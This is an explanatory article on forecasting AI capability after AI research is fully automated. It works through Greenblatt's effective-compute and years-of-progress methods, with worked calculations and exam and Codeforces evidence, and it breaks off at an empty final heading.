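# Forecasting AI capability by extrapolating the pace of earlier progress

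## The question and the two ways of answering it

AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, and when. Much of it works by extrapolation. A forecaster finds a quantity that has grown steadily, such as the computing power companies use to train their models or the scores of successive models on a test, and extends the trend. This gets harder when the pace of growth may change, as it might once AI systems take over AI research.

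Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave a concrete version of that case in his June 2025 essay *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* In his scenario, an AI company fully automates its research, and the automated researchers then spend a year improving the company's software as fast as they can. Greenblatt's median guess is that they gain about six orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) of "effective compute", which is roughly a millionfold increase. The question is what the company's systems can do at the end of that year that they could not do at the start.

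The gain has to come mostly from software, because nobody can build a million times more hardware in a year. New chips and data centres typically take years of manufacturing and construction, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out, whereas a company can put an improved AI system to work on the next improvement almost at once. The case is still hypothetical, though less remote than it was in 2025. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In March 2026, AI systems did 1% of the company's research and development (R&D) work while people supervised them only at a high level, and by August that share had reached 26%.

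### Effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It is a flawed measure for comparing models from different years because developers keep learning to get more out of each operation. This is algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods and data that yields the same performance from less compute, or more performance from the same compute. Effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic progress, is the training compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without the improvements.

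Suppose a company trains a new model with 4 times the compute of its previous one, and its researchers have meanwhile made training 3 times more efficient. To match the new model with the old methods, the company would have needed 4 × 3 = 12 times the compute. So effective compute has gone up 12 times, or a little over one OOM. (Forecasters like to count in OOMs because the factors multiply, and so their logarithms simply add.)

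These numbers are close to real estimates for a single year. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) multiplies 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for growing investment and 3 for better algorithms, and rounds the product down to a factor of 10 a year. Greenblatt uses a factor of about 15.

The idea is older than the current generation of models. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, asked how much more efficient it was to train 2018 models than to scale up 2012 models until they could do the same things. They estimated that the effective compute behind the largest experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million over those six years, with a factor of 300,000 coming from raw compute and 25 from better algorithms.

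Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gave the notion a formal version. They start from a scaling law, an empirical formula for a language model's prediction error, or loss, L:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of the model's adjustable parameters, D is the amount of text in its training data, and E is the error that would remain however large both became. The other letters are constants. The formula treats algorithmic progress as if it increased N and D. A model of a given size in year Y performs like a larger model from a reference year Y₀, whose size is N_eff = N · exp(α′(Y − Y₀)). A similar expression gives the effective data, D_eff. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so effective compute is 6 × N_eff × D_eff. Ho and colleagues fitted this to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute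 needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of around 5 to 14 months. Better algorithms alone therefore reduced the compute needed by a factor of somewhat under 3 a year, with a range of about 1.8 to 5.3 across the interval. The estimate excludes gains made after the main training run, and researchers still dispute how to measure the gains it includes.

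### Why a million times more compute is not yet a forecast

Effective compute equates two ways of reaching the same performance, but it doesn't measure how good that performance is at tasks people care about. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes it as a relative metric, only as informative about risk as the performance measure behind it. Ho and colleagues measure performance by the error in predicting text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older corpus. We can know how far this error has fallen without knowing whether the model can find the fault in a failed training run or choose a sensible next experiment.

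Another difficulty is that a company can use the same gain to run more copies of a model, run them faster, or make them more intelligent. *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, lists this among the limits of effective compute as a concept. Better algorithms may be reducing the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than they extend the frontier, and effective compute does not distinguish between the two. The paper still considers the abstraction useful enough to build on. Chan and colleagues face the same problem when they try to define a single variable for software quality, and they call it frustrating that nobody knows how the variable should trade efficiency against capability.

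Genewein and colleagues consider the growth of compute fairly tractable to forecast, but its translation into capability hard. If each equal step in capability requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, capability grows linearly while compute grows exponentially. If capability is proportional to effective compute, it grows exponentially too. Six orders of magnitude more effective compute would add a fixed amount of capability in the first case and multiply capability by a million in the second.

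### Two routes to an answer

One way is to estimate the conversion directly. The forecaster takes pairs of models whose effective compute differs by a roughly known amount, compares their results on exams or contests that people also take, and calculates how much skill one OOM added. Multiplying by six gives the skill gained in the year after automation. Greenblatt devotes most of his essay to this method and roughly estimates a gain of a little over one standard deviation of human professional skill per OOM, with very wide error bars.

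The other way is to express the coming progress as a number of years at the earlier pace, look at how much capability such years have brought, and extend that rate. For the company in the example, Greenblatt's median is about five years of ordinary progress in one calendar year; on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, he said four or five. He illustrated a five-year jump with the progress from OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, to Anthropic's Mythos 5 of 2026 (actually six years). An advantage of measuring progress in years is that anyone who has used models from both ends of that period has some idea of how large the jump is, whereas nobody has an intuition for a million-fold increase in effective compute.

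The two medians describe the same amount of progress. At 15× a year, one year is about 1.2 OOMs, so five years are about six. Greenblatt calls estimating in years an "alternative approach" because he had already based his main estimate on OOMs, which can be analyzed with several methods that don't immediately carry over to years.

The alternative doesn't require knowing how compute converts into skill. A forecaster needs to know only what the models could do at one date and what they could do some years later, not how much an OOM improves exam results. The forecaster may still use compute, for example by dividing six OOMs by 1.2 to arrive at five years. But this only compares the coming year with past ones, and the estimate of skill still comes from the models' record.

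The method needs a past rate of progress, so someone must have measured capability at two dates on the same scale. That scale must still make sense beyond the best humans, because the extrapolation extends past them. The forecaster must also estimate how many years of progress the automated company will make. This number cannot be estimated from the record of past models, and it may well be the least certain input. Part of the record also does not exist yet, because Greenblatt wants to use the rate from just before full automation, as AI systems pass through the range of human researchers' ability. He thinks the method may turn out to be the best available once that has happened.

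### Full automation and the year of progress

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI R&D into choosing research ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Automation can range from using AI to suggest hypotheses to having teams of AI researchers run the whole process. Greenblatt considers AI R&D fully automated if progress would slow by less than 5% after a company removed all but a tiny number of humans from it, say five or ten, and had a short time to adapt. He keeps a few people because a company that removed everyone might fail the test over a trivial task that nobody had bothered to automate.

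The forecasting group AI Futures Project instead defines its equivalent by skill. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), an "Automated Coder" can replace a project's entire coding staff. Full automation of AI R&D comes later, when a system also matches the top human researcher in research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. Anthropic has reported that AI systems write over 80% of its approved code, which is evidence about coding ability but much weaker evidence about research taste. On the podcast, Greenblatt expected full automation around 2030 or 2031.

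The baseline pace is the rate at which AI capability improved before AI noticeably sped up AI research. A year of progress is the capability gained in one calendar year at that pace. If AI makes five years of progress in one calendar year, the speed-up factor is five.

Greenblatt defines "five years of progress" as what would have happened if compute and staff had kept growing at their usual rate for another five years. This is considerably more than today's researchers would achieve in five years with today's computers. The definition includes growth because the steady pace of past progress depended on it. Companies kept hiring, and the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the last decade, according to Genewein and colleagues. At that rate, training compute alone would grow about a thousandfold in five years. Chan and colleagues note that fields such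 as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have also needed substantially more research labour over time to hold their rate of progress constant, since the easy discoveries are made first.

The automated company does not get that thousandfold increase in compute within its single year, so it has to make up for it with better software. In the example above, five years at 12 times a year multiply effective compute by about 250,000. With compute frozen, algorithms that improve threefold a year would take a little over eleven years to deliver the same factor. Greenblatt's estimate is lower, at very roughly eight years of algorithmic progress for five years of overall progress, because he thinks algorithms and data account for most of AI's gains. He estimates that Mythos 5 took a little over a thousand times as much training compute as GPT-3, and a company that had automated its research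 in GPT-3's day would have had to reach Mythos 5 without that increase. He thinks a developer with today's methods and GPT-3's compute could get a model moderately better than GPT-4, which came out in 2023.

Forecasters have begun to use the unit in surveys. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the probability that AI would compress progress like that of the six years from 2018 to 2024 into two. The specialists' median was 20% and the superforecasters' 8%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that much of the disagreement is about the estimate of years ahead.

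### Other ways of forecasting AI

Most forecasting methods estimate when AI will reach some level of capability, rather than how far it will advance in a given time after reaching it.

The most familiar way is to ask experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that a large 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, 13 years earlier than the median in the previous year's survey. When the same survey asked about full automation of labour, the median was 2116. The 69-year gap between answers to such closely related questions is a reason to doubt both dates. Newer surveys tie their questions to measurements. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026),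 the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028.

Forecasters in a second tradition estimate how much computation the brain performs, or how much it would take to train something like it, and predict human-level AI for the date when that much compute becomes available. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used this method to predict human-level AI for 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020, which already converted algorithmic progress into effective compute, gave a median date of 2050. Later analyses that use newer trends in such models give dates around 2030. The method's weak point is the comparison with the brain, because estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude and nobody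 has shown that general intelligence requires matching it.

A cruder method is to extrapolate revenue. In late 2025, the leading AI companies had combined revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. The AI Futures Project calculated that if this growth continued, their revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group gives this projection some weight, but acknowledges that every earlier fast-growing technology sector has levelled off and that no particular level of revenue corresponds to human-level AI.

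Its own model instead extrapolates a benchmark, METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. This method is the most similar to the one based on years of progress. A plain extrapolation projects the time horizon over calendar time, and the AI Futures Project lists reasons why that trend could change. Growth in compute and staff may slow, and automated research may speed up progress. A forecast based on years of progress accounts for these changes by adjusting the number of years rather than the slope of the trend. It still assumes continuity and cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau, a weakness that Sarma and colleagues find in trend extrapolation generally.

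## The calculation, step by step

To turn years of progress into a gain in skill, a forecaster needs a known distance on some scale of skill and the time AI took to cover it. In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt uses the distance between the median employee of an AI company and its best few research scientists. He explains the method in prose, through two examples. Written out with symbols, it has five steps:

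1. Estimate Y, the years of progress that AI will make in the forecast period.
2. Find T, the calendar time AI took to cross a known gap in skill.
3. Multiply T by a, the average speed-up factor during the crossing. The product aT is the length of the crossing in years of progress.
4. Divide to get the number of gaps AI will cross in the forecast period: N = Y/(aT).
5. Extend the measure of skill by N gaps from where AI stands at the start of the period.

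In the first example, AI makes five years of progress in the year after full automation, so Y = 5. Before that, AI took two years at the baseline pace to get from the level of the median employee to the level of the best few, at which point it could automate the company's research. So T = 2, a = 1 and

N = 5/(1 × 2) = 2.5

By the end of the year, AI would be ahead of the company's best researchers by two and a half times as much as they are ahead of their median colleague.

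Y = 5 is Greenblatt's median estimate, but T = 2 is a hypothetical value he chose to show how the method works. Nobody had observed such a crossing when he wrote the essay, so the 2.5 is not his forecast.

### What one gap is worth

Greenblatt also converts the median-to-best gap into standard deviations (SD). He imagines 2 million people working in software engineering or AI research, with normally distributed skill. The company's median employee might be 1.5 SD above the field's median, and its best few 4.5 SD above it. On a normal curve, these are roughly the 130,000th and the 7th best of the 2 million. The gap is then 3 SD, so 2.5 gaps are 7.5 SD. An AI system that began the year level with the best few and gained 7.5 SD would finish it 12 SD above the field's median, while the best person in the field is about 5 SD above it.

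This is close to the 7.2 SD that Greenblatt gets by the other method, which multiplies 1.2 SD per OOM by six OOMs. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on the crossing time T he happened to choose. If T were three years, the result would be 5 SD.

It's hard to say what an SD means for research output. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) had used the median-to-best gap as a unit two months before Greenblatt, in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario. To estimate how much that gap affects research speed, they asked eight friends who were current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare two imaginary versions of their company, one where everyone was as good as the best employee and one where everyone was as good as the median. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times faster in the first. For research taste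 alone, the figure was 3.25. The sample is small, and Kokotajlo and Lifland had themselves expected a factor of 4, but there is little other evidence.

Kokotajlo and Lifland treat each gap in taste as multiplying research progress by 3.25, so two gaps multiply it by 3.25 × 3.25, or about 10. By the same arithmetic, Greenblatt's 2.5 gaps would multiply it by about 19. This is compatible with counting in SDs if the value of researchers' work is lognormally distributed (its logarithm follows a normal curve), because each additional SD then multiplies the value by a fixed amount.

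The unit also gives "superintelligent" a meaning that readers can check a forecast against. Kokotajlo and Lifland call an AI system a superintelligent AI researcher if it is two gaps above the company's best human, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* keeps that definition. Greenblatt's first example passes that threshold within the year.

### Correcting for the help AI already gave

The first example is simplified, because AI will probably speed up research well before it can do all of it. Greenblatt's other example accounts for this. Suppose AI reaches the level of the median employee at the start of 2027 and fully automates AI R&D at the start of 2028, and that progress during 2027 averages three times the baseline pace. Then T = 1 and a = 3, so crossing the gap took three years of progress at the baseline pace. With Y = 5 as before, N = 5/3, or about 1.7 gaps. That is 5 SD, a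 little short of a superintelligent AI researcher.

Without the correction, the forecaster would calculate 5/1 = 5 gaps, or 15 SD, which counts AI's help twice. The crossing took only a year because AI was helping, and the five years of progress that follow already include AI's help, since Greenblatt measures them in years of progress at a company with only human researchers. Multiplying T by a converts the crossing time to the same unit.

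A forecaster can also skip the correction by comparing the coming year directly with the one before. In the example, progress goes from three times the baseline pace to five times, so the coming year is 5/3 as fast as 2027 and brings 5/3 of a gap, where 2027 brought one. Greenblatt notes that this presumably requires a good understanding of the earlier acceleration, so the forecaster still has to know about *a*.

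The importance of the correction depends on how gradual automation is. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that humans without AI help, working with fixed hardware, would need about five years to get from an automated median researcher to one as good as the best. Their median estimates imply that AI help would shorten this to about four to seven months. If those estimates are right, a forecast that left out *a* would be about ten times too long.

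The table shows how N changes with each input when the gap is fixed at 3 SD. The lower value for Y in the table is close to the view of the researcher Tom Davidson, who, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland, gave a 50% chance that full automation would produce three years of normal progress in one year.

| Case | Y | T | a | N = Y/(aT) | Gain in SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
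| Fewer years of progress | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Crossing takes twice as long | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| AI doubles the pace during the crossing | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Second example | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1.7 | 5 |
| Second example without the correction | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 15 |

T and a affect N only through their product, so overestimating either by a factor of two halves N. Forecasters don't know a to within a factor of two even for the present. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first detailed outside estimate, gives a central figure of about two, meaning that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. If a crossing takes one calendar year and Y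 = 5, N is 4.5 gaps when a is 1.1 and 1.7 gaps when a is 2.9.

### Why the method has to wait

Greenblatt wants to measure how many years of progress AI needs to go from matching the median researcher at an AI company to matching the best, just before full automation. Older data can't be used for this because, although the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is well documented, neither model was anywhere near the median researcher. This is why he says the method can't yet be used to predict what will follow full automation.

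That point had not arrived by November 2026. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still described humans as central to AI development. AI agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, but failing 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (the running of trained models).

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to dating when AI matches human researchers. Its dates come from the AI Futures Project's existing model, restricted to the simulated futures that matched METR's findings about Anthropic. In those futures, the median date for AI's research taste to equal that of a median researcher was September 2026. The median date for an AI system that matches the best human researchers, and so makes human researchers unnecessary, was February 2027.

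If those two dates mark the start and end of a crossing, T is about five months, or 0.42 years. If progress stays at METR's figure of twice the earlier pace, aT is about 0.83 and five years of progress bring six gaps, or 18 SD. But in the model, further automation speeds up progress before February. If a averages 4 over the crossing, five years of progress bring three gaps. Neither number is reliable, because no one has measured the starting point and the end point is a forecast. Several simpler extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028 for the same end point.

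Waiting for real data also has a drawback. The measurement is complete only when the forecast period begins. At five years of progress per calendar year, a company that spends a month working out T will on average have made another five months of progress by the time it has the answer.

A conditional forecast avoids the wait. The forecaster assumes a date for full automation, a date at which AI reached the level of the median employee, and an average speed-up between them. These assumptions give T and a, and the division is the same as before. Greenblatt's second example is a conditional forecast, so its result of 1.7 gaps applies only if full automation arrives at the start of 2028 after a year at triple pace. He did not consider such an early date likely. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which he wrote in 2026 after he had come to expect automation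 sooner, he still put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%.

Greenblatt gives the conditional version as one reason early automation tends to go with faster progress afterwards. If automation comes soon, AI must have been improving quickly beforehand, so there is a faster rate to extrapolate. This is only partly true. Suppose the crossing takes three years of progress whatever happens. A company at three times the baseline pace finishes it in one calendar year and a company at the baseline pace finishes it in three, but N = Y/3 for both. An early date therefore increases N only if the crossing turned out to need fewer years of progress, or if the fast progress beforehand is itself a reason to expect a larger Y. Both seem plausible, but a crossing that takes little calendar time doesn't by itself establish either.

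### What the calculation assumes

The last step assumes that the measure of skill continues smoothly past the best humans. But the measure may have a ceiling, like an exam on which the best people already get nearly full marks, in which case "2.5 gaps above the best" would be meaningless. Or AI may gain 7.5 SD on the measure but do research only slightly better than before. Greenblatt therefore looks for metrics with no obvious ceiling at the top of the human range, such as how effectively a researcher uses compute to find better algorithms.

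Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, have since built a test of almost exactly this. An AI system or a human expert designs experiments for a research problem, and the same coding agent carries them out for both. An AI system that reaches the expert's result with half the computing time scores 2. Once an AI system has beaten the expert's final result, its score depends only on how soon it reached that result, and further improvement doesn't count. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use an earlier AI model, Opus 5.0, as the reference point for the newest models, and multiply the ratios together to convert the scores back to human units.

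Using a gap between people as the unit also assumes that AI moves through the human range roughly as people differ from one another. A company's best researchers are usually good at most parts of the job, but AI's skills are much less even. In 2026 Redwood Research's Greenblatt estimated that AI could handle software tasks about 20 times longer than those in METR's test suite if the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. He had expected a factor of only 4. He also thought that AI's taste and judgement were poor in many domains and were improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to work as an agent. Similarly, in political science, Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those published by a leading political scientist, but mostly fail to choose better questions.

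If AI's profile is this uneven, T has no single value. Suppose AI crosses from median to best in half a year at coding and in four years at research taste, both at the baseline pace. With Y = 5, the first crossing gives N = 10 and the second 1.25. The starting point becomes unclear as well. Full automation can't happen until AI has the last skill that research requires, and by then it may be far beyond any human at the others, so "level with the best few" would describe it poorly. Greenblatt accepts that the comparison with employees may turn out to be unnatural. He would then apply the same division to another metric that continues past the human range, so the gain is Y/(aT) times whatever the metric gained during the crossing. The arithmetic stays the same, but most people would find the result harder to picture than a comparison with employees.

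Even with a suitable metric, the forecaster has to measure the past rate correctly. Jaffe and Sherburn scored the same set of models in two ways. The best models' score had doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 when measured by the computing time needed to match the expert, and every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration, when measured by the quality of the final result. If a forecaster defined a gap as a fixed number of doublings, the time recently taken to cross it would be almost five times shorter on the first measure than on the second, and N would differ by the same factor. Such an error doesn't make the method meaningless, and better data could correct it, but outsiders currently have limited means of doing so. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

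Finally, the calculation requires every year of progress to count equally, so that five years of progress after full automation bring as much per year as the two or three before it. Kokotajlo and Lifland's calculation does not treat years this way. They count years of human research with staff and hardware held constant, and assume that about 10 such years have accumulated when AI matches the median researcher and 5 more when it matches the best. Closing this gap in skill therefore multiplies the total by 1.5, from 10 to 15. They also assume that each further gap of the same size multiplies the total by the same factor. Two more gaps multiply it by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, from 15 to almost 34, so they take 19 years. Dividing by the pace of the first gap would have given 10. If the first gap takes 10 years instead of 5, the next two take 60.

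Greenblatt's year of progress includes growth in compute and staff, which avoids most of this problem, because equal gaps take equal times if the research total grows by the same factor every year. But the automated company's hardware is nearly fixed, so AI labour has to supply that growth. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the same pressure at today's companies, where maintaining a faster pace requires either research labour or compute to grow faster than it used to. A forecaster who overlooks this will set Y too high. Even with the right Y, five years' worth of software improvements could leave AI with less research taste than the earlier rate would suggest, because past progress came from much larger training runs as well as better algorithms, and the larger runs may have improved taste more than coding.

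## The other route: skill gained per tenfold increase in effective compute

Greenblatt's main method converts effective compute directly into skill, at about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. The calculation in years is useful partly as a check on this number.

### What one OOM buys

A company can use a gain in effective compute to run more copies of an AI system, run them faster or make them more skilled. In his Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt thinks one achievable combination for each tenfold increase is 3 times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a 20-fold better rank among human professionals. An AI system as good as the 1,000th best software engineer, for example, would become as good as the 50th best.

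Over six OOMs, these factors compound to roughly 1,000 times as many copies, 4 times the speed and an improvement of eight OOMs in rank. Greenblatt guesses that a company that has just automated its research could run 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, equivalent to a million researchers, with each copy about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher. (The 50 comes from multiplying four guesses, which are 3 for working all hours, 5 for faster thinking, 2 for better coordination and 2 for switching between cheaper and more expensive models, then rounding down from 60.) After six more OOMs, the company would have 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, equivalent to 4 billion people, and each copy would be far better than any human researcher.

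A company might use some of the gain to run more copies because some work benefits more from extra workers than from extra intelligence. A company that wants to train several generations of models in a year also needs short training runs, which favour smaller and faster models. And researchers find many improvements that make a model cheaper or faster without making it more capable. Greenblatt thinks a company that ignored those and pursued only skill would get perhaps 1.3 or 1.4 SD per OOM. If so, the skill forecast doesn't depend much on how the company divides its gains.

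Greenblatt prefers the 1.2 SD gain to the alternative measure, a 20-fold improvement in rank. The two agree only in part of the human range. In a profession of 2 million people, someone who moves from 1.5 to 2.7 SD above the median goes from about 134,000th to about 7,000th, close to a 20-fold improvement. Someone who starts at 3 SD and gains the same 1.2 SD goes from about 2,700th to 27th, a 100-fold improvement. Greenblatt suspects that rank fits better around the level of top humans, because AI has historically taken longer to pass through that range than the SD version would predict. He prefers SDs beyond that level.

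Other forecasters have converted effective compute into different units. An earlier report from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy gave a best guess of four OOMs between AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can perform all of them. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* converts training compute into task length. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* includes a conversion much like Greenblatt's, in which AI's research taste rises by a fixed number of human SDs for each tenfold increase. Its forecast of the time from automated coding to superintelligence is very sensitive to that number.

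### Exam results from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

To get SDs from an exam, Greenblatt takes the percentile each model reached among human test-takers and finds the point on a normal curve with that share of people below it. The gain is the distance between the two points:

gain = Φ⁻¹(p_new) − Φ⁻¹(p_old)

Φ⁻¹ is the function that turns a percentile into a number of SDs above or below the median. On the LSAT, the American law school admission test, GPT-3.5 scored around the 40th percentile, or 0.25 SD below the median. GPT-4 scored around the 83rd, or 0.95 SD above it, a gain of 1.2 SD.

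The percentiles come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Greenblatt uses the version of GPT-4 without image input, since GPT-3.5 had none.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 percentile | GPT-4 percentile | Gain in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 10 | 90 | 2.6 |
| AP Calculus BC | 0–7 | 43–59 | about 1.8 |
| GRE Verbal | 63 | 96 | 1.4 |
| LSAT | 40 | 83 | 1.2 |
| GRE Quantitative | 25 | 62 | 1.0 |
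| SAT Math | 70 | 89 | 0.7 |
| SAT Reading and Writing | 87 | 93 | 0.35 |
| GRE Writing | 54 | 54 | 0 |

Greenblatt concludes that GPT-4 is about 1 SD better than GPT-3.5, based on gains of 0.5 to 1.9 SD on exams of this kind. The gain is a little smaller across the full set of results. OpenAI published usable percentiles for 25 exams, and on ten of them GPT-4 without vision did no better than GPT-3.5. Using the middle of each percentile band, the average gain over all 25 is about 0.8 SD and the median about 0.7. Some of the zeros are artefacts of the scoring. Both models got the top score in three of the AP exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, so no gain could show. AP scores are also coarse. A 4 in World History covers the 65th to the 87th percentile, so a model could improve by 0.7 SD and still get a 4.

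The difference in compute is less certain than the difference in scores, because OpenAI disclosed neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute. Greenblatt relies on an outside estimate that GPT-3.5 used about a tenth of GPT-4's compute, and on GPT-3.5's price per token, which was about a twentieth of GPT-4's. He infers that GPT-3.5 was smaller than the ideal size for its compute, and that GPT-4 was ahead by 1 to 1.5 OOMs of effective compute. Dividing his figure of a 1 SD gain by that range gives 0.67 to 1 SD per OOM. Using the average gain over all 25 exams would give 0.5 to 0.8 SD per OOM.

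The models may also have seen the questions before. OpenAI found that a minority of the exam problems were in the training data, so it ran each exam a second time without them and reported the lower score. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) objects that outsiders cannot check this, because OpenAI did not release the exam sets. The paper tested both models on a separate university exam, where GPT-4 got 24 points out of 40 and GPT-3.5 got 20.5. That put GPT-4 level with the average student, but the improvement over GPT-3.5 was much smaller than on the bar exam.

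These tests are mostly too easy for later models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives results for one model family at three sizes, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which is a cleaner comparison than GPT-3.5 against GPT-4. On GRE Verbal, the smallest model scored 149 and the other two both scored 166 out of a possible 170. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 167. With scores this close to the maximum, the exam can measure the effect of the first increase in size but not the second. On the LSAT, the three models answered 54%, 74% and 81% of questions correctly, so that exam still left some room for improvement in 2024.

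### Reasoning models on Codeforces

Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, rates participants on a scale with no fixed maximum, which makes it better for measuring gains near the top of the human range. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports Codeforces ratings for the company's models trained to reason at length before answering. o1-preview scored 1258 (62nd percentile), its successor o1 scored 1673 (89th), and an early version of o3 scored 2724 (99.8th).

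Greenblatt describes each model as about 1 SD better than the one before. The published percentiles give 0.9 SD for the first step and 1.65 SD for the second, an average of about 1.3 SD. OpenAI had said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. Greenblatt assumes a similar factor between o1-preview and o1, though he has no direct evidence for it. If both factors are right, skill rose by about 2.6 SD over two tenfold increases in compute.

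The tenfold figure covers only reinforcement learning (RL), the stage in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Greenblatt guesses that o3's RL used about as much compute as all of GPT-4's pretraining, the earlier stage of learning from text. If pretraining used 1 unit of compute for all three models, and RL used 1 unit for o3, 0.1 for o1 and 0.01 for o1-preview, then total compute only doubled between o1-preview and o3. Measured against total compute, the return would be 2.6 SD for 0.3 OOMs, which is very large. Greenblatt accepts that looking at RL alone understates the return, but he thinks only mildly, because the early models had done far too little RL for this kind of task and most of the improvement came from fixing that.

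Other features of the evidence make the return look higher than it is. Greenblatt notes that algorithms have recently improved much faster in mathematics and competitive programming than in most domains, and that these gains do not seem to transfer well. A forecast about AI research should probably discount them. Some of the improvement also comes from compute that the models use while answering. OpenAI's o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training for programming contests, had a rating of 1807 by itself and 2214 with a system that generated many solutions and chose among them. The system added about 0.6 SD without any further training.

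The ratings depend on which contests are used. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) rated the same models separately on each division of Codeforces contests. Ratings for OpenAI's o4-mini-high ranged from 1840 to 2235, and those for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1402 to 1838. Each range is about as wide as the rating gain from o1-preview to o1.

Greenblatt also finds steps of about 1 SD on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the USA Math Olympiad. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) placed o1 among the top 500 students in the country on this exam. The number of SDs gained by a jump in rank depends on the comparison group. Going from 500th to 50th is a gain of 1.0 SD in a field of 5,000 but only 0.6 SD in a field of a million. Greenblatt acknowledges that he mixes SDs from different populations, but thinks this matters less than his other sources of error.

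These models are now old, and newer ones are hard to add to the series. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* gives a Codeforces rating of 3455 for the reasoning mode of that name, which Google updated in February 2026, a year after OpenAI's paper. That is 731 points above o3's rating. Between o1 and o3, one SD corresponded to about 640 points, so by the same conversion Deep Think would be a little over 1 SD ahead of o3. But the conversion is doubtful, because few people have ratings that high and the two companies used different problems (Google used 222 problems of at least medium difficulty from April to October 2025, according to its *Gemini 3 Deep Think model evaluation*). The difference in compute between o3 and Deep Think is also not public. A forecaster can therefore estimate roughly how much skill was gained in a year, but can convert that to SD per OOM only by assuming how many OOMs effective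 compute grew in that year.

An AI system has outscored every human contestant on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that the system scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 problems, under the same time and submission limits as the contestants. The best human scored 498.27. A score above everyone's has no percentile, so the conversion that worked for GPT-4 can't be used here. The study also gives another reason to account for compute used at the time of answering. On the 2025 problems, further training raised a small model's score from 130 points to 291, and letting it generate, test and revise its solutions repeatedly raised the score to 468.

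### Go and the human brain

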